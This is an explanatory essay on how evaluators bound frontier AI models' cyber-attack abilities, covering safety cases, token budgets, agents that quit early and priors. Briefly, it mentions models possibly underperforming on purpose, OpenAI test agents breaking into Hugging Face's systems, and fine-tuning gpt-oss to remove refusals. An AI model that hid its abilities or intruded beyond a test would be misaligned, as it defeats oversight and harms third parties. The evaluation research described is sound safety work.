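In November 2024, researchers from AISI and the Centre for the Governance of AI published *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), which applies the argument to cyber attacks in detail. It does so as part of a *safety case*, a structured argument that the risk from a system is acceptable. Britain's nuclear industry introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Goemans and colleagues wanted to spell out the reasoning that AI developers already relied on when they cited test results as evidence of safety.

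Stripped down, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The dangerous ability requires the ability to do a certain easier task.
2. The model fails the easier task.
3. The test drew out the model's full ability.
4. Therefore the model lacks the dangerous ability.

In the template's main example, someone with technical skills but no security training uses a model to attack critical national infrastructure. The attacker would have to find a flaw and then exploit it, so evaluators test each step with a separate set of capture-the-flag exercises. They set the pass mark at the level of a cybersecurity apprentice, ideally by testing real apprentices. If non-experts using the model fall short of that level on even one set, the evaluators treat this danger as ruled out.

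The conclusion follows if all three premises are true, but evaluators are rarely certain of any of them. Goemans and colleagues suggest that future safety cases could attach a probability to each claim. If an evaluator is 90 per cent confident in each premise, and the premises are independent, the chance that all three are true is 73 per cent. The model might lack the ability even if a premise is false, so the evaluator can be at least 73 per cent confident in the conclusion.

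### Choosing a task the danger depends on

A rule-out test needs a task that is easier than the dangerous activity, because someone who can't lift 100 kilograms may still be able to lift 80. A ceiling task is often a poor choice because it may be harder than the activity evaluators are worried about. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, but the NCSC thought that range was probably better defended than many company networks. Sol's failures therefore don't show that it would fail against those companies. Irregular's Elite challenges are even less useful as rule-out tests, because some of them may have no solution.

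Goemans and colleagues recommend testing at least the easiest ways a model could cause harm, since a model that can't manage those is unlikely to manage harder ones. This worked better in 2024 than it does now, because as models master the easy tasks, they fail only on hard ones, and a failure on a hard task rules out much less.

A model that fails a task may still be able to do one that looks harder, because tasks that are harder for people aren't always harder for models. In work that AISI had not fully published as of July 2026, newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30 per cent of tasks, depending on the test suite. A newer model could therefore fail one of these tasks and still be more dangerous than an older model that passes it.

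An attacker might also use a method that nobody thought to test. Goemans and colleagues accept that evaluators can't list every new kind of attack, so they recommend watching for new ones after release. They also warn that commercial pressure could lead evaluators to choose tasks the model does badly on, and suggest asking outsiders to check the choice of tasks.

### When an early step blocks the test

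A model may fail a long task before it reaches the part that evaluators wanted to measure. Claude Mythos Preview got stuck in the IT part of Cooling Tower in April 2026, so AISI cautioned that the failure didn't necessarily show that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems.

Suppose a model gets through the IT part in 5 per cent of attempts, and through the industrial part in 90 per cent of the attempts that reach it. It would complete the range 4.5 per cent of the time, and would have about a 63 per cent chance of failing ten attempts in a row. An evaluator who saw only those ten failures might conclude that the model couldn't attack industrial equipment. But a human attacker who could get through the IT part without help and used the model for the industrial part would succeed 90 per cent of the time.

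Those failures are still evidence that the model can't reliably complete the whole attack without help. To set a bound on its industrial ability, evaluators would have to start some attempts inside the industrial part. Designers who know the solution can do this easily, because they know what an attacker would have gained by that stage. On a network with no planned route, like Zero Energy, evaluators would have to guess what the attacker would have gained.

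The April failure showed little about the limit of Mythos Preview's abilities, since a newer version completed the range the next month. The published results don't show whether the model's industrial skills had improved or it had only become better at getting through the IT part.

### What zero successes can show

Suppose a model does reach the relevant part of a task and fails it 12 times out of 12. The method that gave a lower bound for 12 successes now gives an upper bound. If the model's success rate is p, the chance of 12 failures is (1 − p)¹². Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives an upper bound of p = 1 − 0.05^(1/12), or about 22 per cent.

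In the logistic model, this places the AI model's ability at least 1.26/a below the task's difficulty, where a is the slope of the capability curve. Zero successes set no lower bound on its ability.

An upper bound of 22 per cent offers little reassurance if attackers can keep trying. Even at a success rate of 1 per cent, an attacker who makes 500 independent attempts has a 99.3 per cent chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. The table shows how many failures an evaluator would need to see before the bound became useful against such an attacker.

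| Failures with no success | Highest compatible success rate | Chance of at least one success in 500 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 22% | Almost 100% |
| 60 | 4.9% | Almost 100% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 99.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 39% |
| 29,200 | 0.01% | 5% |

AISI spent an average of about $10 per run on a set of cyber tests with a limit of 50 million tokens. At that price, 29,200 runs of a single task would cost about $290,000.

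Assuming that attempts are independent can mislead in both directions. If a model fails a task because it lacks some piece of knowledge, it may fail every time, and 500 attempts would be no better than one. Nguyen and Fithian's finding that models tend to solve a given software task either every time or never suggests that this is common. But an attacker can try 500 different targets, and a model that always fails on one may succeed on another.

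How much repetition helps an attacker also depends on the kind of attack. Repeated attacks on a monitored network may alert its defenders, but someone looking for flaws in a copy of a program on their own computer can fail thousands of times without anyone noticing.

### Larger budgets

The bound from zero successes applies only to attempts like those in the test. In the AISI example above, a model succeeds 5 per cent of the time with a budget of 2 million tokens and might succeed 30 per cent of the time with 50 million. Twelve attempts would all fail about 54 per cent of the time with the smaller budget, but only about 1 per cent of the time with the larger one.

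AISI and Irregular found that recent models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual, so many earlier failures may have been of this kind. AISI found that its cyber success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. In the example, each doubling adds about 5.4 points. Extending the straight line backwards gives a success rate of zero at about 1 million tokens. A model tested at that budget would seem to lack the ability entirely, even though doubling the budget would produce some successes.

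*Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports the same pattern on AISI's ranges. Performance rose with the logarithm of the token budget and did not level off. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 per cent and required no special skill from the person running the model.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), the AISI-led study on which the institute's July 2026 follow-up is based, extended the work to other fields. The researchers tested six models on five benchmarks outside cyber security and added earlier AISI results on capture-the-flag tasks and The Last Ones. The table shows how much the average score rose when the budget exceeded the usual one. The last column converts each gain into points per tenfold increase in budget, because some budgets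 grew much more than others.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Extended budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
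| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench's gain looks small only because the researchers raised its budget by just over a third. All six models were still improving when they reached the limit. The FrontierMath figure is imprecise because it comes from only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models.

These results don't mean that a larger budget would fix every failure. On HealthBench, a score at the usual budget is close to the best the same setup would reach at any budget. METR (2026) similarly suggests that an evaluator can report a plain score if a larger budget hardly changes it, but otherwise needs a measure that accounts for the budget.

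In cyber security, evaluators mostly haven't reached that point. All ten models that McFadyen and colleagues examined on capture-the-flag tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at 100 million. The other two had levelled off. The researchers think Claude Sonnet 4.5 had reached the limit of its ability, while the newer version of Mythos Preview levelled off because it was already completing most of the range. Sonnet 4.5's failure supports an upper bound, at least for that range and setup.

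The test itself can still cause a levelling-off. McFadyen and colleagues note that limits on time or turns, or poor handling of a model's earlier work, can flatten a curve. Scores also depend on feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting models submit further answers added 25 points when the researchers told them whether each answer was right, but only 9 when they didn't. An attacker usually finds out whether an attack has worked, so a test that allows only one submission may underestimate what the model could do in practice.

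AISI is trying to define a "minimum informative budget", beyond which a model stops solving new tasks, and hopes to predict the results of large-budget runs from small-budget ones. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* gives some grounds for this hope. Its full evaluation used 535 runs with up to 50 million tokens each, but 20 runs that stopped at 1 million tokens were enough to distinguish successive generations of models. However, the researchers found it hard to predict which new tasks a new model would solve. Short runs can therefore help to rank models, but they are poor at predicting results on the tasks that a rule-out test depends on.

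### Agents that stop too early

A large budget makes no difference if the model doesn't use it. Kang, Gwon and Park (2026), in *Stopping Is Not the Limit*, studied two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and MiMo-V2.6-Pro, on the 41 browser flaws in the original ExploitBench. Each attempt was limited to 2,000 model responses, or turns. Under the benchmark's standard rules, an attempt ends when the model replies without using a tool, usually to say that it has finished or that further progress is impossible. More than 90 per cent of both models' attempts ended this way before reaching the turn limit.

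The researchers then reran the models, and each time a model stopped, they told it to keep working. When a model's record of its work grew too long, it wrote a summary and continued from the summary. DeepSeek's average rose from 3.1 to 4.9 of the 16 stages, and MiMo's from 3.0 to 5.4.

Most of the gains came early. DeepSeek gained an average of 1.57 stages between turns 101 and 200, but only 0.04 between turns 501 and 600. By then, it was trying to stop on 42 per cent of its turns. An evaluator could easily have taken this slowdown for the limit of the model's ability.

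Kang and colleagues suspected that the summaries contributed to the problem, because they often recorded a stage as impossible when the model had only failed to reach it. DeepSeek later reached a stage it had called impossible in about 11 per cent of the cases they compared, and MiMo did so in about 14 per cent. Attempts without such a judgement reached the stage about twice as often. So a model's statement that a task is impossible is weak evidence that the model can't do it.

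The researchers developed a method that gives the model a fresh start when it keeps stopping and records these judgements as unproven. They compared the methods on the 21 flaws that Mythos Preview had fully exploited in earlier tests, so they knew success was possible. The table shows the share of stages each model reached in at least one of three attempts.

| Method | DeepSeek | MiMo |
|---|---|---|
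| Attempt ends when the model stops | 25% | 32% |
| Model continues from ordinary summaries | 49% | 53% |
| Model continues with fresh starts and revised summaries | 52% | 67% |

Under the standard rules, MiMo never took full control of the program in 63 attempts. The usual calculation gives an upper bound of 4.6 per cent on its average success rate. With the new method, it took full control on 5 of the 21 flaws, so it succeeded in at least 8 per cent of its attempts. The original bound was statistically sound, but it applied only to the model under a stopping rule that anyone running the model could change.

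The additional effort was cheap, raising the average cost of a DeepSeek attempt from $0.21 under the standard rules to $2.82 with the new method. The study covers only two models and one kind of target. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown whether the judgements of impossibility caused the lack of progress or merely accompanied it. Continuing also helped DeepSeek less on the 20 harder flaws, where it gained 1.2 stages, than on the others, where it gained 2.4.

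Mahran (2026) argues in *What Lies Beyond Perception* that behavioural tests can't rule out that a model is underperforming on purpose, so anyone who uses only such tests to show that a model lacks an ability has to assume it is cooperating.

### How OpenAI applied its Critical threshold

OpenAI used a rule-out argument when it placed GPT-5.6 Sol below the Critical level for cyber security. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (9 July 2026) reports that Sol could find flaws and produce parts of an attack, but could not carry out a complete attack on a hardened target by itself. In tests on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, OpenAI found that Sol did not produce a full working attack "under the conditions tested".

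The browser tests fit the argument well for one of the two ways to reach Critical, which is building working attacks on unknown flaws in many hardened systems. A model that can't build such an attack for either of two browsers probably can't build them for many systems. The tests are less relevant to the other way, which is carrying out new kinds of attack given only a broad goal, because an attacker might take over a hardened network without breaking into a browser. Sol's later failures on Zero Energy provide some of the missing evidence, and they support OpenAI's decision in hindsight.

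OpenAI's evidence about elicitation was weaker. The company later found that a limit on turns had lowered Sol's score on the newer version of ExploitBench, though not by enough to explain its gap with Astra. It had also acknowledged in July that benchmark thresholds can't capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools. It gave this uncertainty as one reason for releasing Sol in phases and with stronger safeguards.

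The argument failed for the next model, Astra. On 7 August, 29 days after Sol's system card appeared, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. The model's early results were so strong that OpenAI no longer had the failures that the argument depends on. OpenAI had not yet concluded that Astra was Critical, but because it might be, the company paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring the model for risky actions during training and testing.

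On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold, the first of its models to do so. Its strongest evidence came from the expert-led tests in which Astra broke into a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system. A few successes were enough to show that Astra met the threshold, but no practical number of failures could have shown as firmly that it didn't.

Even so, the decision required some judgement. OpenAI's statement describes Astra as able to exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems, but the published demonstrations involve only a few products, so a sceptic could say that OpenAI had not shown "many". The company had good reason not to wait for more demonstrations, since treating a weaker model as Critical would mainly delay its work and inconvenience some users. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed the Critical designation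 on 3 September, when the company released Astra with stronger protections.

A model below Critical, the highest level of danger, can still do serious harm, so ruling out that level doesn't show that a model is safe to run without strong controls. Earlier that summer, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, and OpenAI had not designated any earlier model as Critical.

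### What a rule-out test can support

A model that fails an easy task after a serious effort to help it succeed is less likely to be dangerous than one that passes, which matters because developers have to decide whether to release models. Mahran quotes Barnett and Thiergart, who argued in 2024 that evaluations can establish only lower bounds on AI abilities. They are right if a bound has to be a proof. But someone who refuses to draw any conclusion from failures would have to treat a weak model from 2022 and GPT-6 Astra as equally likely to be Critical.

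Evaluators can strengthen the argument by making the test more thorough. Goemans and colleagues recommend improving the model's prompts and tools, and training it further on similar tasks, until no avoidable failures remain and more work brings little improvement. Independent reviewers should then read the records of individual attempts. Even this may not be enough. Kang and colleagues found that one method produced further gains after progress under another had almost stopped.

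Evaluators therefore also need a margin. Goemans and colleagues suggest setting the pass mark well below the dangerous level, so that a model that performs somewhat better in the real world still isn't a threat. The logistic model gives a rough idea of how large the margin has to be. In AISI's example, the increase in success rate from 5 to 30 per cent corresponds to an ability gain of 2.1/a. If a model fails all 12 attempts on the small budget, its success rate there could still be as high as 22 per cent, and the same gain would raise that to 70 per cent on the large budget.

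A stronger test would use the large budget from the start. Suppose a model fails 300 times with 50 million tokens on a task that is easier than the dangerous one by 4/a. Its success rate is then at most 1 per cent on the test task and about 0.02 per cent on the dangerous one. An attacker with 500 independent attempts would have at most a 9 per cent chance of succeeding. Without the easier task, evaluators would need about 16,000 failures on the dangerous task to reach the same bound. The calculation assumes that evaluators know how much harder the dangerous task is, and that the capability curve keeps its shape at very low success rates. They can check neither assumption directly, so the 9 per cent is only a rough guide.

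The resulting claim should include its conditions and date. The evidence on Sol supports the claim that in July 2026, with the tools and budgets OpenAI used, the model could not complete attacks on the hardened targets in the tests and was unlikely to meet the Critical threshold. It doesn't show what Sol could do with better supporting software a year later. As AISI points out, falling prices also give more people access to larger budgets, so a bound that depends on attackers having little money will weaken even if the model never changes.

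In other industries, engineers update a safety case for as long as the system is in use. Goemans and colleagues recommend the same for AI, with a plan for revising the argument when new evidence appears and another for withdrawing the model quickly if the argument fails. But a developer can't withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. If a developer had released MiMo because the model never took full control of a browser program in 63 attempts, the developer could have corrected its safety case after Kang and colleagues published their results, but could not have recalled the model.

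## How can evaluators reason about a limit they have not observed?

When OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, it had to choose safeguards for a model whose limit nobody had found. Evaluators similarly don't know a model's limit when it gets a full score on their test. They can combine the score with what they already believed about the model, or change the test until the model starts to fail. Every method uses an assumption in place of the missing failures, so the accuracy of the estimate depends on that assumption.

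### Starting from prior beliefs

In Bayesian statistics, an evaluator starts with a *prior*, the probabilities they assign to different levels of ability before the test, and updates it with the results. Suppose an evaluator thinks a model is equally likely to be at any of five levels: 2 logits below the task's difficulty, equal to it, or 2, 4 or 6 logits above it. A *logit* is a gap of 1/a on the ability scale, where a is the slope of the capability curve. The model succeeds in 12 of 12 runs, as GPT-6.2 Astra did on Zero Energy. The evaluator multiplies each level's prior probability by the chance that a model at that level would succeed in all 12 runs, then rescales the products so they add up to 100 per cent.

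| Ability relative to the task | Probability before the test | Chance of 12 successes in 12 | Probability after the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 logits | 20% | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |
| 0 | 20% | 0.02% | 0.01% |
| +2 | 20% | 22% | 11% |
| +4 | 20% | 80% | 40% |
| +6 | 20% | 97% | 49% |

The full score practically rules out the two lowest levels but barely helps distinguish between the two highest. A model at +2 is about 900 times as likely to get a full score as a model at 0, while a model at +6 is only 1.2 times as likely as one at +4.

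The upper end of the estimate therefore depends on the prior. If a second evaluator starts with six equally likely levels, the extra one at +8, the same 12 runs leave a 66 per cent chance that the model is at +6 or higher, compared with 49 per cent for the first evaluator. A third evaluator uses the original five levels but gives them starting chances of 10, 20, 40, 20 and 10 per cent, from lowest to highest, and ends with 28 per cent at +6. If +4 and +6 started out equally likely, it would take about 190 successes in a row to make +6 even 20 times as likely as +4.

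Evaluators can base a prior on other tests. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, which is a reason to give less weight to the highest levels of ability. Evaluators can also use the trend across earlier models, but the trend is least reliable when a model breaks it, which is when a safety test matters most. For example, a prior built on AISI's original estimate that cyber time horizons double every eight months would have given too little weight to high levels of ability. Evaluators can at least repeat the calculation with several reasonable priors and publish all the results, so readers can see how much the conclusion depends on the prior.

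### Handicapping the model

Evaluators can reduce a model's time, tokens, tools or starting access until it begins to fail, instead of looking for a harder task. AISI does this with the token cap on its timed tasks. The solve times on Zero Energy already provide a similar test, because a run that took 15 hours would have failed under a 10-hour limit. The fastest GPT-6.2 Astra run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, and the median times show how many runs each model would have completed under two longer limits.

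| Time limit applied afterwards | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 0 of 12 | At most 5 of 11 |
| 15.4 hours | 6 of 12 | At most 5 of 11 |
| 42.6 hours | At least 6 of 12 | 6 of 11 |
| Full time allowed | 12 of 12 | 11 of 11 |

The two models had the same success rate at the full time, but GPT-6 Astra's median time was about 2.8 times as long. AISI could draw the complete curves from the individual solve times without rerunning either model.

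Solve times also let evaluators use unfinished runs. Researchers who study how long patients survive after a treatment often lose contact with some patients. They count each of those patients as alive up to the last contact and assume nothing about what happened next. Evaluators could do the same with the GPT-6 Astra run that an infrastructure problem cut short. If the problem occurred after 20 hours, the run would show only that the model needed more than 20 hours on that attempt.

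GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are similar. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI notes that Sol might have solved the range with more time, more tokens or different prompting. Its solve time is therefore longer than its runs allowed, and may be infinite.

Applying a time limit afterwards assumes that the model would have worked the same way under a real one. A model told it has five hours may drop its slower experiments and try its most promising idea first, so GPT-6.2 Astra might have scored above zero. It might also have rushed and made mistakes that it otherwise avoided. Evaluators have to set a real deadline to find out how a model performs under one. Hours are also an unreliable measure of effort because they depend on how fast the company's computers run the model, so a cap on tokens gives a fairer comparison.

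A handicap shows how easily a model solves this task, but evaluators need more information to predict which harder task it would fail. Suppose a model typically needs 15 hours and has 120 available. If solve time doubles with each extra logit of difficulty, the model could finish about half its runs on a task 3 logits harder. If solve time increases tenfold per logit, it could do so only on a task less than one logit harder. Evaluators can measure this relationship only on tasks whose difficulty they know, and it may not hold for harder ones.

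Taking away tools may reveal little about the limits of a model that can make its own. The Astra models built or repaired tools when they had nothing suitable, so removing some of the standard tools might only have slowed the models down.

### Adding one difficulty at a time

According to Mathur, AISI plans to strengthen the network isolation in the next version of Zero Energy and to test models from both outside and inside the network. Comparing the two would show whether a model fails because it can't get in or because it can't take control afterwards. If a model succeeded in 12 of 12 runs from the inside and 3 of 12 from the outside, getting in would probably be the harder part. Attackers who already had access could still use the model effectively.

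Evaluators could build more versions by restoring other conditions that Zero Energy lacked. They could install the latest security updates, turn on the Windows protections for login secrets, or add a security team. Together with the outside starting position, that makes four possible changes. Testing the original network and each change separately takes five versions, while testing every combination takes 16. With 12 runs per version, at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 per run, running the model would cost about $10,000 for five versions and $32,000 for 16. These figures exclude staff, who would cost much more, particularly the security team.

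The cheaper design could miss defences that work well only together. For example, a security team may have little effect on a model that gets through quickly and quietly, but a large effect if updated software forces the model to make many attempts that are easy to detect.

The order in which designers add defences can also mislead them. Suppose a network has two routes to the goal, and each of two defences blocks a different route. The model still succeeds after the designers add the first defence, because the other route is open, but it always fails after they add the second. Whichever defence they add second therefore seems solely responsible for stopping the model.

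To arrange different targets from easy to hard, evaluators need a way to score them. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* describes a method that its designers apply before they test any model. They split an attack into steps and score how much each step demands of five skills, such as finding software flaws and avoiding detection. A score below 4 means that a newcomer to security research could do the work, and a score of 9 or more means that it usually requires top skills. This formula combines the skill scores, c, into one score for the step:

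step score = ln(sum of exp(c) − (n − 1))

Here ln is the natural logarithm and n is the number of skills. Skills that score zero add nothing, and the hardest skill largely determines the result. A step that scores 3.0 on one skill and 1.9 on another gets 3.2 overall, while a step that scores 3.0 on both gets 3.7. Irregular uses the same formula to combine the steps, then adds up to two points for the planning needed to coordinate the attack.

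Irregular tried the method on a ten-step exercise modelled on the operations of a hacking group that many attribute to Russian foreign intelligence. No step scored above 3.4, but the whole exercise scored 5.4, which Irregular considers suitable for an experienced researcher. By the same formula, 32 steps that each scored 3.0 would add up to 6.4 before adding the points for planning.

The formula agrees with the logistic model if each point equals one logit and the steps are independent. When failures are rare, the chance of failing a step is roughly exp(difficulty − ability), and the chance of failing somewhere in the attack is roughly the sum of the chances for each step. But the scores need not measure difficulty for AI models, and Irregular doesn't claim they do. It scores difficulty for people because that idea is better established, and it calls the scale subjective.

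Designers also need to know the steps before they can score them, so the method works better on ranges with a planted route than on networks like Zero Energy.

### Choosing each task from the last result

Once evaluators have a set of graded tasks, they don't have to run every model on all of them. They can use *adaptive testing*, as the GMAT business school exam does, which gives harder questions after right answers and easier ones after wrong answers. After each answer, a computer updates its estimate of the person's ability and looks for a question the person has about a 50 per cent chance of answering correctly, because that result provides the most information. The test ends after a fixed number of questions or when the estimate is precise enough.

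In the Bayesian example, the first evaluator was left with possible ability levels of +2, +4 and +6. On a task 5 logits harder than the original, models at those levels would succeed about 5, 27 and 73 per cent of the time. Weighting these rates by the evaluator's probabilities gives an expected success rate of 47 per cent, so this is a good task to try next.

Suppose the model solves it in 8 of 12 runs. The first evaluator's probability for +6 rises from 49 to more than 98 per cent. The second evaluator, who included a level at +8, now assigns about 98 per cent probability to +6 and less than 1 per cent to +8. The evaluators still disagreed after the 12 successes, but they now almost agree because a model at +8 would rarely fail four of 12 runs.

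An adaptive test needs tasks of known difficulty at every level. After a model gets a full score on the hardest task, the test has no suitable task left to select. Uneven abilities can also cause problems. A model that fails an early task for some unusual reason may then receive only easier tasks, although it could have solved harder ones of another kind.

AISI has released a related tool called optstop, which continues an evaluation where results are uncertain and stops where estimates are precise or stable enough. This saves money that evaluators can spend elsewhere. But they have to decide which estimate should be precise, because after a long series of successes, a success rate can look precise while the results still set no upper bound on the model's ability.

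### Joining tests into one scale

When one test becomes too easy, evaluators can link it to a harder one through models that have taken both. Suppose an old model scores 27 per cent on benchmark A, a newer one scores 88 per cent on A and 12 per cent on benchmark B, and the latest scores 73 per cent on B. If both benchmarks have a slope of 1, B is 4 logits harder than A, the newer model is 3 logits above the old one, and the latest is 3 logits above the newer one. The latest model is therefore 6 logits above the old one, even though the two have no benchmark in common.

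The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, applies this idea to many models and benchmarks at once. It uses the logistic formula, giving each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, and fits these values to the scores. No model has to be tested on every benchmark, as long as enough benchmarks have models in common.

At the top of the scale, the result depends on the few benchmarks that the best models haven't saturated. In the example, only B separates the two latest models. If B's slope were 0.5 instead of 1, the same scores would put them 6 logits apart instead of 3. Evaluators estimate a benchmark's slope from models that score at different levels on it, and a new, hard benchmark has few such models. A few questions can also change the best models' estimates a lot. On a 50-question test with a slope of 1, going from 48 to 49 right answers adds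 0.7 logits, and a perfect score leaves no finite estimate. Any number that an index then gives the model is an extrapolation based on its other scores or on assumptions built into the method.

Linking also treats ability as one quantity, which works better when the tests measure similar skills. Sol solved 15 per cent of the challenges in Irregular's FrontierCyber suite and GPT-6 Astra solved 38 per cent, a difference of 1.2 logits. On Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra's 11 successes put it at least 1.2 logits above the task's difficulty. If Sol failed that task 12 times, it was at least 1.3 logits below, so the gap between them was at least 2.4 logits.

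Part of the mismatch probably arises because the average score on a mix of easy and hard challenges rises gradually as models improve, whereas success on a single task can rise steeply. The models may also have improved more at long attacks than at separate challenges. Only two models took both tests, so evaluators can't tell how much each explanation contributes. They can place Zero Energy's difficulty between the two models' abilities, but they can't say how far GPT-6.2 Astra is above it.

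### Training the model to do its worst

A developer can also look for an upper bound by trying to make the model as dangerous as possible. OpenAI's researchers did this for biology and cyber security before the company released gpt-oss, an open-weight model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure and perhaps millions of dollars for computing. The attacker could train gpt-oss further but not build a comparable model from scratch.

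The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing harmful requests. This training cut its refusal rate to nearly zero without reducing its general abilities. They then used OpenAI's most effective internal methods to train it on tasks in the two dangerous fields.

A released model's failures can be misleading. The released gpt-oss scored zero on one biology test because it refused to answer, but after the extra training it scored above the human experts. It was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even though the researchers had trained it on data for that skill.

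To interpret the scores, Wallace and colleagues compared the retrained gpt-oss with OpenAI o3, which OpenAI had placed below its High risk level in both biology and cyber security. The retrained model did slightly better than o3 on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and worse on the others. On external biology tests, the two were about equal on average. The retrained model did worse than o3 in cyber security. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

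The argument assumes that OpenAI's researchers did at least as well as any later attacker would. That was reasonable for attackers in 2025, since few had comparable methods, data or computers. The researchers also found that, in biology, taking the model's most common answer from several attempts brought no further improvement, which is some evidence of a plateau. But attackers can keep working on an open-weight model for years, with training methods that didn't exist at its release. The comparison also depends on OpenAI having judged o3 correctly.

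The researchers did not give such training to the other open-weight models in their comparison. They acknowledge that their comparison therefore underestimates what those models could do in the worst case, so the study may overstate how much gpt-oss added to the danger.

Evaluators can also use fine-tuning to test a safeguard. In October 2026, AISI reported on open-weight protein models whose training data had been filtered by developers to limit what the models learn. AISI found that the filtering was effective but would not necessarily withstand fine-tuning.

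Evaluators would learn more from giving extra training to a model like Sol than to one that already has a full score. If Sol still failed Zero Energy after training aimed at network attacks, that would be much better evidence of a limit than its original failures.

### Forecasts and the race to build tests

Forecasting a test's result lets evaluators check whether they understand the model and the task as well as they think. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, so the result also showed that AISI had misjudged the models, the network or both.

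Forecasts are more useful when they include probabilities. One common scoring rule squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0. If a model succeeds, a forecast of 10 per cent gets a penalty of 0.81, and a forecast of 50 per cent gets 0.25. A single bad score proves little, since events with a 10 per cent chance should happen one time in ten. Repeated errors in the same direction, such as AISI's underestimates of cyber progress in 2026, are more informative.

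The forecast should also specify the test conditions. Because the router error changed the starting position, AISI would have learned more about which part of its reasoning was wrong if it had made separate forecasts for attacks from outside and inside the network.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* reports that AISI sees "currently no evidence" that the acceleration in cyber abilities will slow. That is true of the results so far, but the success rate on a saturated test couldn't reveal a slowdown. Thesis9 adds that AISI can't put a precise number on how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones. Without that number, completing one and then the other shows rapid progress but not its exact rate. Solve times on Zero Energy would be a better indicator of a slowdown than the success rate.

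Designers have to forecast progress because models improve while a test is being built. Suppose designers take five months to build a range, as AISI did with Zero Energy, and want it to remain unsolved for a year after that. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every eight months, it will grow by a factor of about 4.4 over those 17 months. If it doubles every 4.7 months, AISI's later estimate, it will grow by a factor of about 12. If the faster rate is right, a range designed for the slower one would be solvable about ten months after work began, five months into its intended year.

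Harder tests also cost more to make. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that a company asked Chris Canal's evaluation firm, EquiStamp, to build a harder cyber benchmark around serious, unpublished software flaws. Canal said his firm would have to buy information about the flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each. At that price, twenty flaws, the number in OpenAI's newer version of ExploitBench, would cost $1 million to $2 million. Each flaw would also lose much of its value as a test once its details became public.

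Limited time with the model also constrains evaluators. Some told Axios that they now get days instead of weeks to study a model before its release, often through a connection that limits how much they can use it. Twelve runs of 15.4 hours would take almost eight days one after another, so AISI, which tested GPT-6.2 Astra over four days, must have run several at once. An evaluator who could run only one at a time would have finished about six in four days, and six successes in six runs give a lower bound of only 61 per cent on the success rate.

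Evaluators can build harder tests before they need them, but they can't get more time with a model unless its developer agrees. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that evaluators have to stay on good terms with the companies because access is voluntary. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, argues for testing during training, since a dangerous model could cause harm before its release. Earlier testing would also give evaluators more warning that they need a harder task. They would still have to test the finished model, because further training could change its abilities.

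### Reporting a result

A report of a full score should state the test conditions, the lower bound on the model's ability, what remains untested and when readers should stop relying on the conclusions. The lower bound remains valid, because a model that solved a network in November could still solve the same network a year later. But conclusions about the danger to other networks become outdated as defences change and more people gain access to similar models.

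One way to set an expiry date is to estimate when similar abilities might become widely available. If open-weight models catch up with GPT-6.2 Astra as quickly as some recent ones caught up with earlier closed models on AISI's cyber tests, they could do so as early as March 2027, four months after Astra's release. AISI cautions that the gap it measured can't be used to predict whether open-weight models will match the more recent jumps in ability, so March is a sensible time to review the evidence rather than a forecast of when they will catch up.

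A short statement of GPT-6.2 Astra's result could read:

AISI ran a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra 12 times on the Zero Energy range between 10 and 13 November 2026, with the model's cyber safeguards and internet access turned off. The model could reach protected internal machines from the start but had no login details. The network had automated defences but no security team. The model reached the goal in all 12 runs, taking a median of 15.4 hours and 73.1 million tokens. If the runs were independent, its success rate under these conditions is at least 78 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. The results set no upper bound on the model's ability, and they do not show how it would perform from outside the network, against a security team, or with the latest updates and all Windows protections in place. These conclusions are due for review by 1 March 2027, or earlier if AISI publishes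 results from a new version of the range.
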